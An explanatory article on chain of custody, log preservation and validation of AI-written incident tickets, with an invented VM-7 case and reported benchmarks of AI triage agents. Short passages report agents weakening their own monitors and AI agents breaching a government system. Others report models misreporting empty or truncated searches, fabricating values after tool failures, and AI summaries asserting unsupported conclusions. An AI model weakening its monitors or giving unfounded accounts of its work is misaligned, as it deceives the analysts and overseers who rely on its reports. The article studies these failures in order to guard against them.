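# Chain of custody and validation in AI-assisted incident response

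## How an incident is recorded, from alert to closed ticket

Incident response is the work of detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from a security or operational failure, such as a stolen password, ransomware or a service that stops responding. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles their alerts, does much of this work. The team opens a ticket for each case, where responders record the evidence, their own actions and the outcome until someone closes it.

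Other people often act on a closed ticket without opening the underlying logs. Chain of custody and validation give them grounds to rely on the ticket. Chain of custody is the documented history of who collected, held, changed or read a piece of evidence, and when. Validation means checking a statement or a completed step against the evidence. Both practices predate AI, but they are harder to carry out when a language model reads the logs and writes the account that people rely on.

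The current US guide to incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it in April 2025 as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, replacing a 2012 version. Organisations outside government follow it voluntarily. The guide defines an event as anything observable that happens on computing equipment, such as a login attempt or a software update. An incident is something that, without lawful authority, damages or is about to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaks or threatens to break law or security policy. Somebody has to decide which events are incidents, and the ticket records that decision.

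According to Nelson and colleagues, incidents in 2012 were fairly rare, and responders usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves people from across the organisation and outside it. A responder who joins in the third week learns about the first night largely from the ticket.

### The steps

Revision 3 lists outcomes under six headings, three of which (Detect, Respond and Recover) make up incident response itself. It no longer explains how to carry out each task, because the details vary too much between organisations and change too often. The seven steps below are a simplified path through Detect, Respond and Recover. Real teams split and name the steps differently, and the steps overlap.

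A case usually begins with an alert. When Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked SOC staff what triggers a response from their team, 86% named alerts from endpoint security, the software that watches individual computers, and 78% named automated alerts from a SIEM, which gathers logs from many sources and searches them together. Reports from users followed at 77%, and evidence that the team's own analysts had gone looking for at 63%. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider having software create and assign a ticket for certain kinds of alert, so a ticket can exist before anyone has looked at the case.

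The next step is triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert or pass it on for deeper investigation. The NIST guide calls for a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred, then an estimate of its severity and urgency. Responders should not just take cases in order of arrival, since they never have time to treat them all equally. Sometimes another company does the triage. Crowley notes that organisations often hand monitoring to an outside provider, either for nights and weekends or as a first line that escalates cases to internal staff. The internal analyst then starts from the provider's description of the case.

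During the investigation, responders work out the sequence of events, the machines and accounts involved in each, and the root cause. They also have to estimate how far the incident reaches, which Nelson and colleagues rate among the hardest parts of the job. To do so, they look for signs of the intruder both on the known target and on machines that nobody has yet reported. A team that searches superficially may underestimate the incident and leave it running elsewhere indefinitely. The guide also calls for a record of the investigators' own actions, kept in a paper logbook or through automatic session logging, with its integrity protected.

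Containment stops the incident from spreading. Responders may disconnect a machine from the network or quarantine a malicious file, and security software can do some of this automatically. Eradication, which often comes next, removes what the attacker left behind and closes the way in by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the vulnerability. The two are easy to confuse in a write-up. Switching off a machine contains it, but whatever let the attacker in is still there when someone switches it back on.

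Recovery brings systems back to normal. The team checks a backup for signs of compromise before restoring from it, then checks the restored system and deals with the root cause before putting the system back into use. Nelson and colleagues recommend that responders work with the system's owners to confirm that the restoration succeeded, and keep monitoring the system's performance afterwards.

The summary appears once in this list, but in practice people write it several times. Under the NIST guide, the record of every open incident should include a current summary, the indicators of compromise (technical traces that suggest an intrusion), the status of each assigned action and the next steps. A longer after-action report at the end covers the incident, the response and the lessons learned.

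The last step is closing the ticket. Under the guide, recovery ends when criteria are met and the documentation is finished, and an organisation can use software to block closure until such criteria are met. Once the ticket is closed, the case leaves the daily queue and few people have a reason to reread the logs.

### Who relies on the ticket

Many people have a stake in an incident. Nelson and colleagues name senior leadership, who may have to approve shutting down a critical service; lawyers, if a prosecution or lawsuit is possible; press officers; human resources, if an employee is suspected; and the owners of the affected systems. The organisation may also have to notify customers, regulators and the police, under laws and contracts that differ by sector and place. Regulators typically ask about facts, such as whether the attacker reached personal data, and the person drafting the reply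 is more likely to look in the ticket than in raw log files.

Other responders also depend on the closed ticket. If the same alert fires a month later, the earlier ticket is an obvious place to look, and a verdict of "harmless" there gives the analyst some reason to repeat it. An error in the ticket can therefore affect decisions on cases its author never saw.

In Crowley's survey, the number of incidents handled was the most commonly reported SOC metric, at 70%, as it had been for ten years running. It was also the metric organisations most often used to set the SOC's budget. Crowley objects that it measures only how busy a team is. It also doesn't distinguish tickets with correct conclusions from tickets with wrong ones.

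### Records, summaries and checks

A source record is a log entry or other piece of evidence in the form a person or program collected it. A typical log entry gives a time, a machine, an account and an action. An AI summary is text that a language model writes about source records. It derives from the evidence and is not evidence of the incident, although it may be good evidence of what the model produced and when.

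True explanations and checked explanations are easy to confuse because they often overlap. Suppose a log records a login to an employee's account from Lisbon at 23:10, and an AI summary correctly attributes it to her travelling for work. The log contains only an address and a time, with nothing about her travel plans. If nobody has checked her calendar or called her, the explanation is a guess, but it looks the same on the page as one that someone checked. If a colleague then calls her and records her answer in the ticket, later readers have a reason to believe the explanation, even though its wording hasn't changed.

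Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a ticket is in good order, because a team whose summaries are right 95% of the time still cannot tell from the text which ones are wrong.

Source records can also be unreliable because a system clock was wrong, logging was off, or an intruder with enough privileges deleted entries. Chain of custody addresses only the part of this problem that begins once someone has collected the record. It is separate from validation, which compares the summary with the record. Responders might store a log file with perfect care but never compare the summary with it, or they might compare every sentence of the summary with a log file that someone had already altered.

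Nelson and colleagues observe that teams may not follow formal custody procedures for every incident, since most malware cases, for example, never lead to a prosecution. They still count the data collected as evidence, in the broad sense of grounds for belief or disbelief, and ask organisations to preserve its integrity and provenance (where the data came from). That seems the right standard for ordinary tickets, because somebody will probably act on them even though few will ever reach a court.

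### Where AI tools come in

Revision 3 offers limited help with AI. In the May 2026 slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) noted that the guide does not assume defenders use AI, and asked which example incidents would justify new guidance.

NIST is addressing this in a second document, the Cyber AI Profile. It released a preliminary draft in December 2025, and the profile was still a draft in August 2026, when NIST published the *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* by Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026). The draft places AI at nearly every step of the workflow. AI tools pick out the important alerts from large volumes, summarize alerts and route cases to the right analyst. They support triage, recommend containment steps and help people decide when to escalate. During recovery, they can propose which systems to restore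 first and draft outgoing messages. Some teams are also experimenting with several AI agents that identify attacks and act against them together, while checking one another.

NIST's draft attaches conditions to these uses, including human review and validation when teams triage incident reports, and a comparison of AI estimates of an incident's scope with ground truth. It also advises teams to preserve the logs, inputs, outputs and decision chains of their AI systems. However, its only advice on recording the actions of an investigation in AI-enabled defence is that standard practice applies. This is a little thin, because when an AI agent investigates, its searches are actions of the investigation, and a logbook designed for human analysts may have no place to record them.

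AI tools are already widely used in security operations centres (SOCs). In the survey that Crowley wrote up for SANS, a security training institute, 79% of the 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools in their SOC, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% used them without one, in many cases as individual analysts, and Crowley describes such use as lacking consistent validation. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which draws on a different survey, similarly reports that 77% of organisations had adopted AI for cybersecurity, most commonly for phishing detection (52%) and intrusion and anomaly response (46%). In that survey, 41% named the need for human oversight as an obstacle.

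Neither percentage measures how many teams let a language model write their tickets, because "AI or machine learning" also covers anomaly detectors of a kind that SOCs used long before chatbots. The SANS survey also had commercial sponsors, though selling such tools is not SANS's main business. Another SANS survey, of 536 security and IT professionals, is more relevant. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), analysts now use generative AI for tasks from log triage to incident write-ups. In the same survey, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including confident output that turned out to be wrong.

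### An invented example: the VM-7 ticket

The following ticket is invented. It concerns VM-7, a virtual machine, which is a computer that exists as software on a shared physical server. The ticket holds six source records, all from one night.

| Record | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 01:52 | Login as root from an outside address |
| L2 | 01:55 | Creation of a scheduled job |
| L3 | 01:56 | Download of a file |
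| L4 | from 02:05 | Port scanning |
| L5 | 02:21 | VM-7 disabled |
| L6 | – | Query of the storage-access logs: timed out, returned nothing |

Root is the account with full control over a machine. A scheduled job is a command that the machine runs automatically at a set time. Scheduled jobs are useful to administrators, and also to intruders who want to keep their access. Port scanning means checking computers' network ports, where programs accept connections, to find out which are open. Storage-access logs list who read or copied stored files.

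From this material an AI tool wrote the ticket's summary, which contains four claims:

1. An outsider logged in at 01:52.
2. The machine was disabled at 02:21.
3. No data were accessed.
4. The owner has fixed the configuration.

All six records are in the ticket beside the summary, and an analyst could compare them with the four claims in a couple of minutes.

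## Preserving logs so that others can check them later

Others can check the VM-7 summary against its six records only while the records exist and nobody has altered them. Most systems delete their logs on a fixed schedule, even during an investigation. A log pasted into a ticket is plain text that anyone with editing rights can change. The logs therefore have to be preserved before the analysis, and well before anyone gives them to a language model.

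### How long logs last

The evidence that disappears fastest is usually in a machine's memory, which holds the running programs, open network connections and sometimes passwords. Nearly all of it is lost when the machine loses power. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Special Publication 800-86, 2006) suggests collecting network connections first from a running computer, then login sessions, then the contents of memory. Whoever disabled VM-7 at 02:21 may have destroyed such evidence about the port scan if they switched the machine off rather than disconnecting it from the network. L5 doesn't record which they did.

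Log files last longer, though the default limits are often short. Microsoft keeps the sign-in logs of Entra ID, its cloud login service, for seven days on the free plan and 30 days on paid ones. Amazon's cloud service shows customers the last 90 days of administrative actions, such as creating a machine. It doesn't record who read an individual stored file unless the customer turns on and pays for that logging. A Windows computer normally overwrites its oldest security events once the log reaches a size limit, so a burst of activity shortens the period the log covers.

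Customers can extend most of these limits, and some recent cases suggest that they should. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga lists delays in incidents caused by AI developers' own agents. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach from May. With a 30-day limit, the affected organisation's logs from the day of the incident would have been gone by then in all three cases. With a 90-day limit, Australia would have had six days left to copy them. Three cases chosen by a vendor are a poor guide to the typical delay, but they show that a 30-day limit can easily run out before anyone knows to look.

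A 2021 White House memorandum told US federal agencies to keep most logs searchable for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18. But even two years of storage-access logs are of little help if every query times out. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now wants agencies to build their logging strategy around whether they can use the logs when an attack hits.

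### From the original log to the model's copy

The procedure has six steps, and their order matters.

1. Find out what will expire first. The team lists the systems that may hold evidence and the date on which each will delete it, then starts with the nearest date. NIST's forensic guide also weighs how useful the data are likely to be and how much work it takes to get them. In the VM-7 case the storage-access logs deserve an early place, because nobody has managed to read them yet.
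2. Copy the records in the format the system exports, together with the hours around them. L1 to L5 are five lines that somebody picked out of a much longer log. A reviewer who wonders whether the intruder had already logged in at 23:00 needs the lines that nobody picked.
3. Hash the copy at once, before anyone opens it in a program that might change it. A hash is a short value computed from the file, which changes if the file changes.
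4. Store the copy where the investigators cannot alter it. Cloud providers sell storage with a lock that blocks changes and deletions until a set date, even by an administrator.
5. Record each access: who opened the copy, when and why. An AI tool needs an entry too, with the account it used and the person or automatic rule that started it.
6. Only then give a model something to read, and make it a second copy. If the tool cuts long lines short or converts the times, the damage stays in the working copy.

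The lock in step 4 has to apply to AI tools as well as people. The TechRadar article advises companies to keep records out of an agent's reach, because agents have weakened their own monitors before. It also recommends relying on a log the agent did not write, the one kept by the system it acted on.

When ransomware is spreading, responders sometimes have to contain it before they fill in custody forms, which is defensible if the ticket records that choice. But most of the steps for preserving logs need no human attention at the time. The software that opens a ticket after an alert can also export the relevant logs, hash them and write them to locked storage. Someone has to set this up beforehand, which is probably most of the work, and test the export after each system change.

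### What a hash can and cannot show

SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same value. If someone changes 01:52 in L1 to 01:53, about half of the bits change, so comparing the old and new values reveals the edit. There is no known practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 value. Researchers have made pairs of different files that share an MD5 or SHA-1 value, so those older functions are a bad choice for new evidence.

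A separate hash for each record reveals an edit but can miss a deletion, because someone could remove L3 along with its hash. A hash chain deals with this by computing each value from the record and the value before it. Write H for the hash function, r₁ to r₆ for the six VM-7 records, and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. Then

h₁ = H(r₁), and hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ) for i = 2 to 6.

Suppose somebody later deletes L3, the file download. An auditor who recomputes the chain then joins L4 to h₂ instead of h₃. She gets a different value at that step and every later one, so her final value doesn't match the stored h₆. Inserting or reordering records has the same effect. The auditor needs to trust only h₆ to check all six records.

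That value has to come from somewhere the person who altered the records could not reach. Anyone who controls the whole store can delete L3, recompute everything after it and leave a chain that passes verification. Someone could also drop L6 from the end, since the first five records form a valid chain by themselves. The usual safeguard is to send the latest value at regular intervals to somewhere outside the store, such as another department or an outside timestamping service. The custody log needs the same protection because it is also a file that can be altered.

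A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone hashed it. The intruder on VM-7 had root access and could have deleted a line at 01:58. If the team copied and hashed the log at 03:00, the altered version will pass every later hash check. A log with a wrong clock or a missing hour will also pass. Sending log entries to a second machine as they are written gives an intruder less time to tamper with them. It also helps to compare the log with other sources. For example, the 01:52 login should have left a trace in the firewall's log, which an intruder can't change with root access to VM-7 alone.

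A log's hash can change even when nobody has tampered with the log. For example, opening the log in a spreadsheet and saving it can change the date format, which changes the hash. The team then has to find out what changed, which is easy if the locked original still exists and may be impossible if it doesn't.

### The query that timed out

Without L6, the ticket would have a gap that at least three different events could explain. An analyst, or a tool that saves only results, might well leave L6 out because its query returned nothing, which makes it look like the least useful of the VM-7 records.

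| What happened | What the analyst can conclude |
|---|---|
| The query finished, logging was on, and no line matched | The logs show no access in the period searched |
| The query timed out | Nothing about access |
| The query finished, but logging was off | Nothing about access |

The summary's third claim, that no data were accessed, needs at least the first of these. L6 records the timeout. If the ticket keeps L6 as a failed query, a reader can see that the claim has no support from the storage logs. If it keeps only an empty result, the reader may mistake that for confirmation.

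The record of a failed query should therefore include its exact text, the storage and period it covered, the account that ran it, the time it started, the error message and any partial results. L6 has no time, so a reader can't tell whether the query ran before or after someone disabled VM-7, or how long the team has left before the storage logs expire.

Someone should then run the query again, perhaps over a shorter period, and store the second attempt as a new record beside L6. If the new query succeeds and finds no access, the third claim is right, but overwriting L6 would hide the fact that the AI tool wrote the claim without any basis.

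### Keeping the AI's own work

An AI tool that investigates a case leaves evidence of what it did, and a reviewer may need that evidence as much as the logs. NIST looked at related problems in a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants and published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. NIST's notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

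One gap the report identifies is that investigators have trouble reproducing an incident. According to ExecutiveGov, AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so running the system again may not show what happened the first time. Participants wanted better evidence preservation and a way to trace work across several agents. They also said that vendors often hold the technical records, and called for audit rights and evidence commitments in contracts.

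In the speakers' abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, argued that forensic work fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. This presumably means the model, settings and inputs needed for a rerun. In the same document, James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged, and Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services told teams to arrange in advance for logs of prompts, the text that people and programs send to a model.

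These are practitioners' judgements, some from companies that sell products in this area, and no measurements of how often evidence goes missing accompany them. The workshop was also mainly about attacks on AI systems and harm that such systems cause. Still, the same difficulty applies to a SOC's AI assistant. If the assistant writes that no data were accessed and a regulator later asks why it said so, asking the model again may not produce the same sentence, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version by then.

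The practical response is to save the work when it happens. For each investigation, a team would keep the following.

| Item | What a later reader can find out |
|---|---|
| Model name, version and settings | Whether a fault discovered later could have affected this case |
| Instructions to the model | Whether somebody had set it to be brief, say, or to expect false alarms |
| Each query, with its time and its result or error | What the tool searched for, and what it never searched |
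| Records supplied to the model | Whether it received a log whole, cut short or not at all |
| The output as the model first produced it | What the summary contained before anyone changed it |
| Human edits, with names and times | Which wording a person chose |

The list of records supplied to the model is easy to overlook. A ticket might hold all six VM-7 records while the tool that wrote the summary received only five, without the one that shows the timeout. A reviewer who doesn't know this could spend a long time trying to work out why the summary omits the timeout. The same list also supports links from statements to records, which can't be reliably rebuilt afterwards. A model's own description of what it did can't replace the query log, because that description is also model output that somebody would have to check.

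The advice for AI developers goes further. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists collecting and retaining evidence among ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. The agencies recommend preserving the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its working environment as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A SOC that rents a model over the internet has no weights to preserve, but it can save the model's inputs and outputs and ask the vendor to state in the contract how long each version will stay available.

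#### Privacy and cost

Storing the AI's own work is cheap. If an investigation involves 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, at about four characters each, it takes up about 0.8 megabytes of text. Ten thousand investigations a month make 8 gigabytes, and storing a full year of them costs a few dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Raw logs can be far larger, especially storage-access logs, which have a line for every file that anyone opens. A team that needs to save money should probably cut back on raw logs, by keeping the routine ones for a shorter time and copying the relevant part into locked storage whenever a ticket opens.

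Privacy is the harder constraint on preserving logs. MeriTalk reports that the workshop's participants saw a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records and protecting the sensitive information in them. Logs contain names, addresses, working hours and sometimes a password that someone typed into the wrong field. An AI tool gathers such details from many systems into one prompt, which is then stored in another archive and possibly on a vendor's servers. European data protection law also forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

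Hashing an IP address does not make it anonymous, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and an ordinary computer can hash them all to find the match. Better options are to remove personal details from the copy the model reads, limit who can open the locked original, and set a deletion date at the start. On that date, the team deletes the file and records the deletion in the custody log, which keeps the file's hash. Later readers can then see that the file existed and why it is gone. The AI's instructions, queries and drafts are worth keeping as long as the ticket, since people may rely on the ticket for years.

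### What standards and courts require

The official standards largely agree on what good custody involves. NIST's 2006 forensic guide calls for a log of who handled the evidence, secure storage, analysis of copies only, and checks that both original and copy are intact. If a team is unsure whether to preserve something, the guide's default is to preserve it.

Under ISO/IEC 27037, a 2012 international standard on handling digital evidence, another examiner should get the same result by repeating the procedure with the same tools under the same conditions, and also with different tools under different conditions. A search of a preserved log normally meets this test. An AI summary of the log often doesn't, even when it is accurate, because a second run may produce different wording or pick out different events. The log and the search can therefore be relied on as evidence in a way that the summary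 can't.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, on which Nelson and colleagues built their guide, covers preservation in two items. RS.AN-06 applies to the record of the investigators' own actions and RS.AN-07 to data about the incident, and teams should preserve the integrity and provenance of both. An AI tool's queries belong under RS.AN-06 and the logs it reads under RS.AN-07, so a team that preserves its logs but discards the tool's queries has met only RS.AN-07. These documents are voluntary for most private organisations, and none of them determines whether a court will accept a record.

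In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is what the party says it is. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, calls this a low standard, and in practice a gap in the custody record usually reduces an item's weight rather than excluding it. Under Rule 901(b)(9), one way to meet the test for computer records is to describe a process and show that it produces an accurate result.

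Two provisions added in 2017 often let parties authenticate electronic records without a live witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that a record came from an electronic process that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows the same kind of certification for data copied from a device or file, if the person authenticates the copy by a process of digital identification. The rule's official note gives matching hash values as the standard example. For VM-7, a technician could certify how the system generated L1 under Rule 902(13), and that the copy in the ticket matches the export under Rule 902(14). The party offering the records must notify the other side, which can still object.

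A certificate of this kind is much less useful for an AI summary. It could establish that a particular model produced the text at a particular time. But Furman stresses that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity, not reliability, so if the summary said that no data were accessed, the certificate would not show that this was true.

#### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap. Federal courts already require an expert witness to show that an opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. But a party might avoid that scrutiny by offering an AI system's conclusion directly, or through an employee who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. Under the draft in Furman's report, the party would still have to meet the standard for expert testimony. It would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, though in exceptional circumstances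 a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

The draft's explanatory note lists factors for a judge to consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, what it deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. A SOC that had saved its model version, queries and inputs could answer the question about records, but it would have more difficulty showing that others can reproduce the output, for the reasons raised at NIST's workshop.

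The rule is not in force and may never be. The advisory committee published an earlier version for comment in August 2025 that used the broader term "machine-generated" evidence. It applied only to output that a party offered without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human witness, and it exempted simple instruments such as thermometers. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice still objected that this version could make routine items such as location data harder to admit. The objection matters for incident logs, which are machine-generated but involve no AI judgement. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a memorandum to the committee with a related warning, that repealing the existing rule on computer processes could have unintended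 effects on simple machine evidence.

In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence but decided not to seek another round of comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. On 15 October the committee heard from experts, who, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), struggled to separate AI output from the ordinary use of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that the project was close to being shelved by early November.

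The committee has also drafted a rule on fabricated evidence, Rule 901(c), which it is holding in reserve. The draft's definition of AI-made content includes text, such as logs, which a language model can easily imitate. A party who challenged a log would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The party offering the log would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. A hash sent to an outside timestamping service on the night of the incident would be strong evidence against a claim that someone made up the log months later. Disputes over AI-fabricated evidence still seem rare. Baker Botts cites a survey in which only 15 of 931 judges reported a deepfake challenge.

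### The comparison with police reports

Police already face the problem of others relying on an AI-written account. Products such as Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. Most people who use the report will never go back to the recording, just as most people who use an incident ticket will never go back to the logs.

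In court, though, a defence lawyer can ask the officer who signed the report whether they saw something themselves or the program took it from the audio, which sentences are theirs, and what they deleted. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told the Associated Press in 2024 that prosecutors never want an officer to say on the witness stand that the AI wrote it. That September, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept AI-drafted reports. It had seen an otherwise excellent one that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene.

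An officer can't answer such questions convincingly if the first draft is gone. The digital rights group EFF argues that the technology is designed to obscure which parts of a report came from AI, so that it is hard to tell whether an officer is lying about it. California's legislature took up the issue in Senate Bill 524, which the state's public defenders sponsored. Their director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth". An analysis for the California State Assembly also raised the concern that officers who trust the tool too much will review its reports less critically.

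California's governor signed the bill on 10 October 2025. Under the law, a police report must name each AI program used and prominently state that AI wrote it in full or in part. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require such disclosure, although EFF also credits Utah. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the officer must also sign the report to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. The police agency must keep the first draft for as long as the final report, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It must also keep an audit trail of who used the AI and which footage the report drew on. The draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement.

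According to another analysis by the California Legislature, the bill defines a first draft as the initial document produced by AI alone. That definition is sensible for incident tickets too, because anyone can compare the first draft with the signed version and see every change. But if the two are identical, the officer may have checked every line against the recording and found no mistakes, or may have signed without reading. To tell which happened, a reviewer would need to know whether the officer opened the recording, which an access log can show.

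California's list omits the model version, the instructions and failed searches, all of which an incident team needs. That may be reasonable for a tool that drafts from one recording, since a reader can check the draft against the recording. But an AI tool in a SOC chooses which logs to search, and a reader can't tell from the draft alone which searches failed or which ones the tool never ran.

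## When an AI investigates an alert and decides to close it

An AI tool can now search preserved logs during triage and work out what an alert means. The language model writes a search request, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes either another request or a decision.

Suppose the 01:52 root login on VM-7 set off an alert. The model might search for everything else that VM-7 logged between 01:00 and 03:00. If the search returns the scheduled job and the file download, the model has good grounds to escalate the alert to an analyst. But if the query uses "VM7" and the log uses "VM-7", the search returns nothing, without an error message.

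Escalating a harmless alert wastes an analyst's time, but the analyst will usually notice the mistake. Closing an alert about a real attack (a false negative) is worse, since the mistake may never be noticed once the alert has left the queue. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for a SOC, a human analyst must close the ticket and bear the responsibility. That requirement offers no protection if the analyst accepts the tool's verdict without looking at the logs.

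### A test with 1,247 alerts

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how often a model closes alerts caused by an attack. They built a test called ALERT-BENCH by replaying four days of recorded logs, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. For each alert, the model could search for related alerts, look up an address or user name, count alerts over a period, or look for unusual patterns. It then had to escalate or close the alert without seeing the correct answer.

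Tsegai and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They organised its reasoning in five common ways and ran each of them on every alert, for a total of 6,235 investigations.

| Approach | How it works | Most searches allowed | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Runs a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 7 | 115 (51.1%) |
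| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 5 | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens per alert and missed 67 more attack alerts. The evidence was usually available, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were caught by at least one of the five approaches. Tsegai and colleagues then reviewed the transcripts to see what had gone wrong.

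### Empty searches

ReAct, Direct-Prompt and Self-Refine all closed attack alerts more often when their investigations retrieved no records. ReAct closed 69 of the 70 attack alerts where this happened, but only 47 of the 155 where at least one search returned something. Direct-Prompt closed 44 of 55 and 47 of 170, respectively, and Self-Refine closed 50 of 52 and 65 of 173.

An empty search was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. Across the five approaches, the model closed the alert without retrieving any records in 1,148 investigations, and in 211 of these (18.4%) the alert came from the attack. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample, so closing alerts at random would have been wrong about as often. When the model had retrieved at least one record, about 9% of its closures were wrong. Closing alerts without records is easy to overlook in practice because the other 937 such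 closures were correct.

Empty searches correlate with wrong verdicts, possibly because hard alerts produce both. But some evidence suggests that the searching itself matters. Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated similar numbers of the 120 attack alerts where both found records (85 and 79, respectively). ReAct did worse overall partly because it more often found no records. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, and 11.9% after two empty searches.

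A search can come back empty because nothing happened, or because the model asked for the wrong name, the wrong hour or the wrong log. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in commercial data services. One people-search service listed 28,417 results for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", and it reported success both times. In 41% of the 94 test runs that ended with an empty result, the model told the user that nothing existed. Models tried a different search term in only 11 runs, and none of those attempts recovered any data. The study used no security logs, but a SIEM search for a misspelt machine name fails in the same way. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with the platform they used for the measurements.

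Li and colleagues recommend repeating an empty search without the filter. For VM-7, that would mean requesting all machines' records between 01:00 and 03:00. If thousands of lines come back, logging was on, and the model can see how the machine's name appears in the log. The model then has to search again with the corrected name. One model in the study dropped its filter, received 42.6 million rows about everyone, and then guessed another term.

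A failed search is different from one that finds nothing, and models seem to handle failures well if the software reports them. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that never returned a usable answer. When the tool returned an error or timed out, the model never made up a value or a false excuse in 172 attempts. When the tool reported success, the model did so in 39 of 86 attempts if the value was blanked out and in 7 of 86 if there was no data. Sethi and colleagues then added a one-sentence instruction to state, before answering, whether the retrieval was OK or had failed. Misreporting across the whole test fell from 97 of 688 answers to 6.

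The timed-out query on VM-7 is therefore fairly safe as long as the connecting software reports the timeout to the model instead of returning an empty list. Cut-off results are harder to spot. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the model then presents as all of them.

The model may also search a log that the SOC doesn't have. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt past intrusions as logs and gave AI agents different parts of them. In one case, the logs from individual computers recorded which program had created a file that the attacker used. The agent found this record when it had all the logs, but not when it had only the logs from individual computers. It instead queried a web-access log that was not among them, and never found the record, which was still available.

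### When the model reviews its own decision

Two of the five approaches end with a review, and in both cases the review made the results worse.

Self-criticism in Self-Refine changed 95 decisions. It corrected 16 and made 79 wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification changed 157 decisions, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Its main error was reversing correct escalations, which cut the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67.

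In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model retrieved no new record before changing its conclusion. It reread the same material, along with its own earlier reasoning, and interpreted it differently. That isn't validation, even if it is labeled verification in the transcript. A ticket note that the AI double-checked its conclusion should carry little weight unless the note lists the records checked.

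These results come from one model and two ways of prompting a review, so they don't show that every AI review is harmful. A review that leads to new searches may work better.

### No extra care before closing

Wrongly closing an alert is a worse mistake than wrongly escalating one, so a model should search more before closing than before escalating. Tsegai and colleagues found no consistent difference. Depending on the approach, the model made between 14% fewer and 25% more searches before closing an alert than before escalating one.

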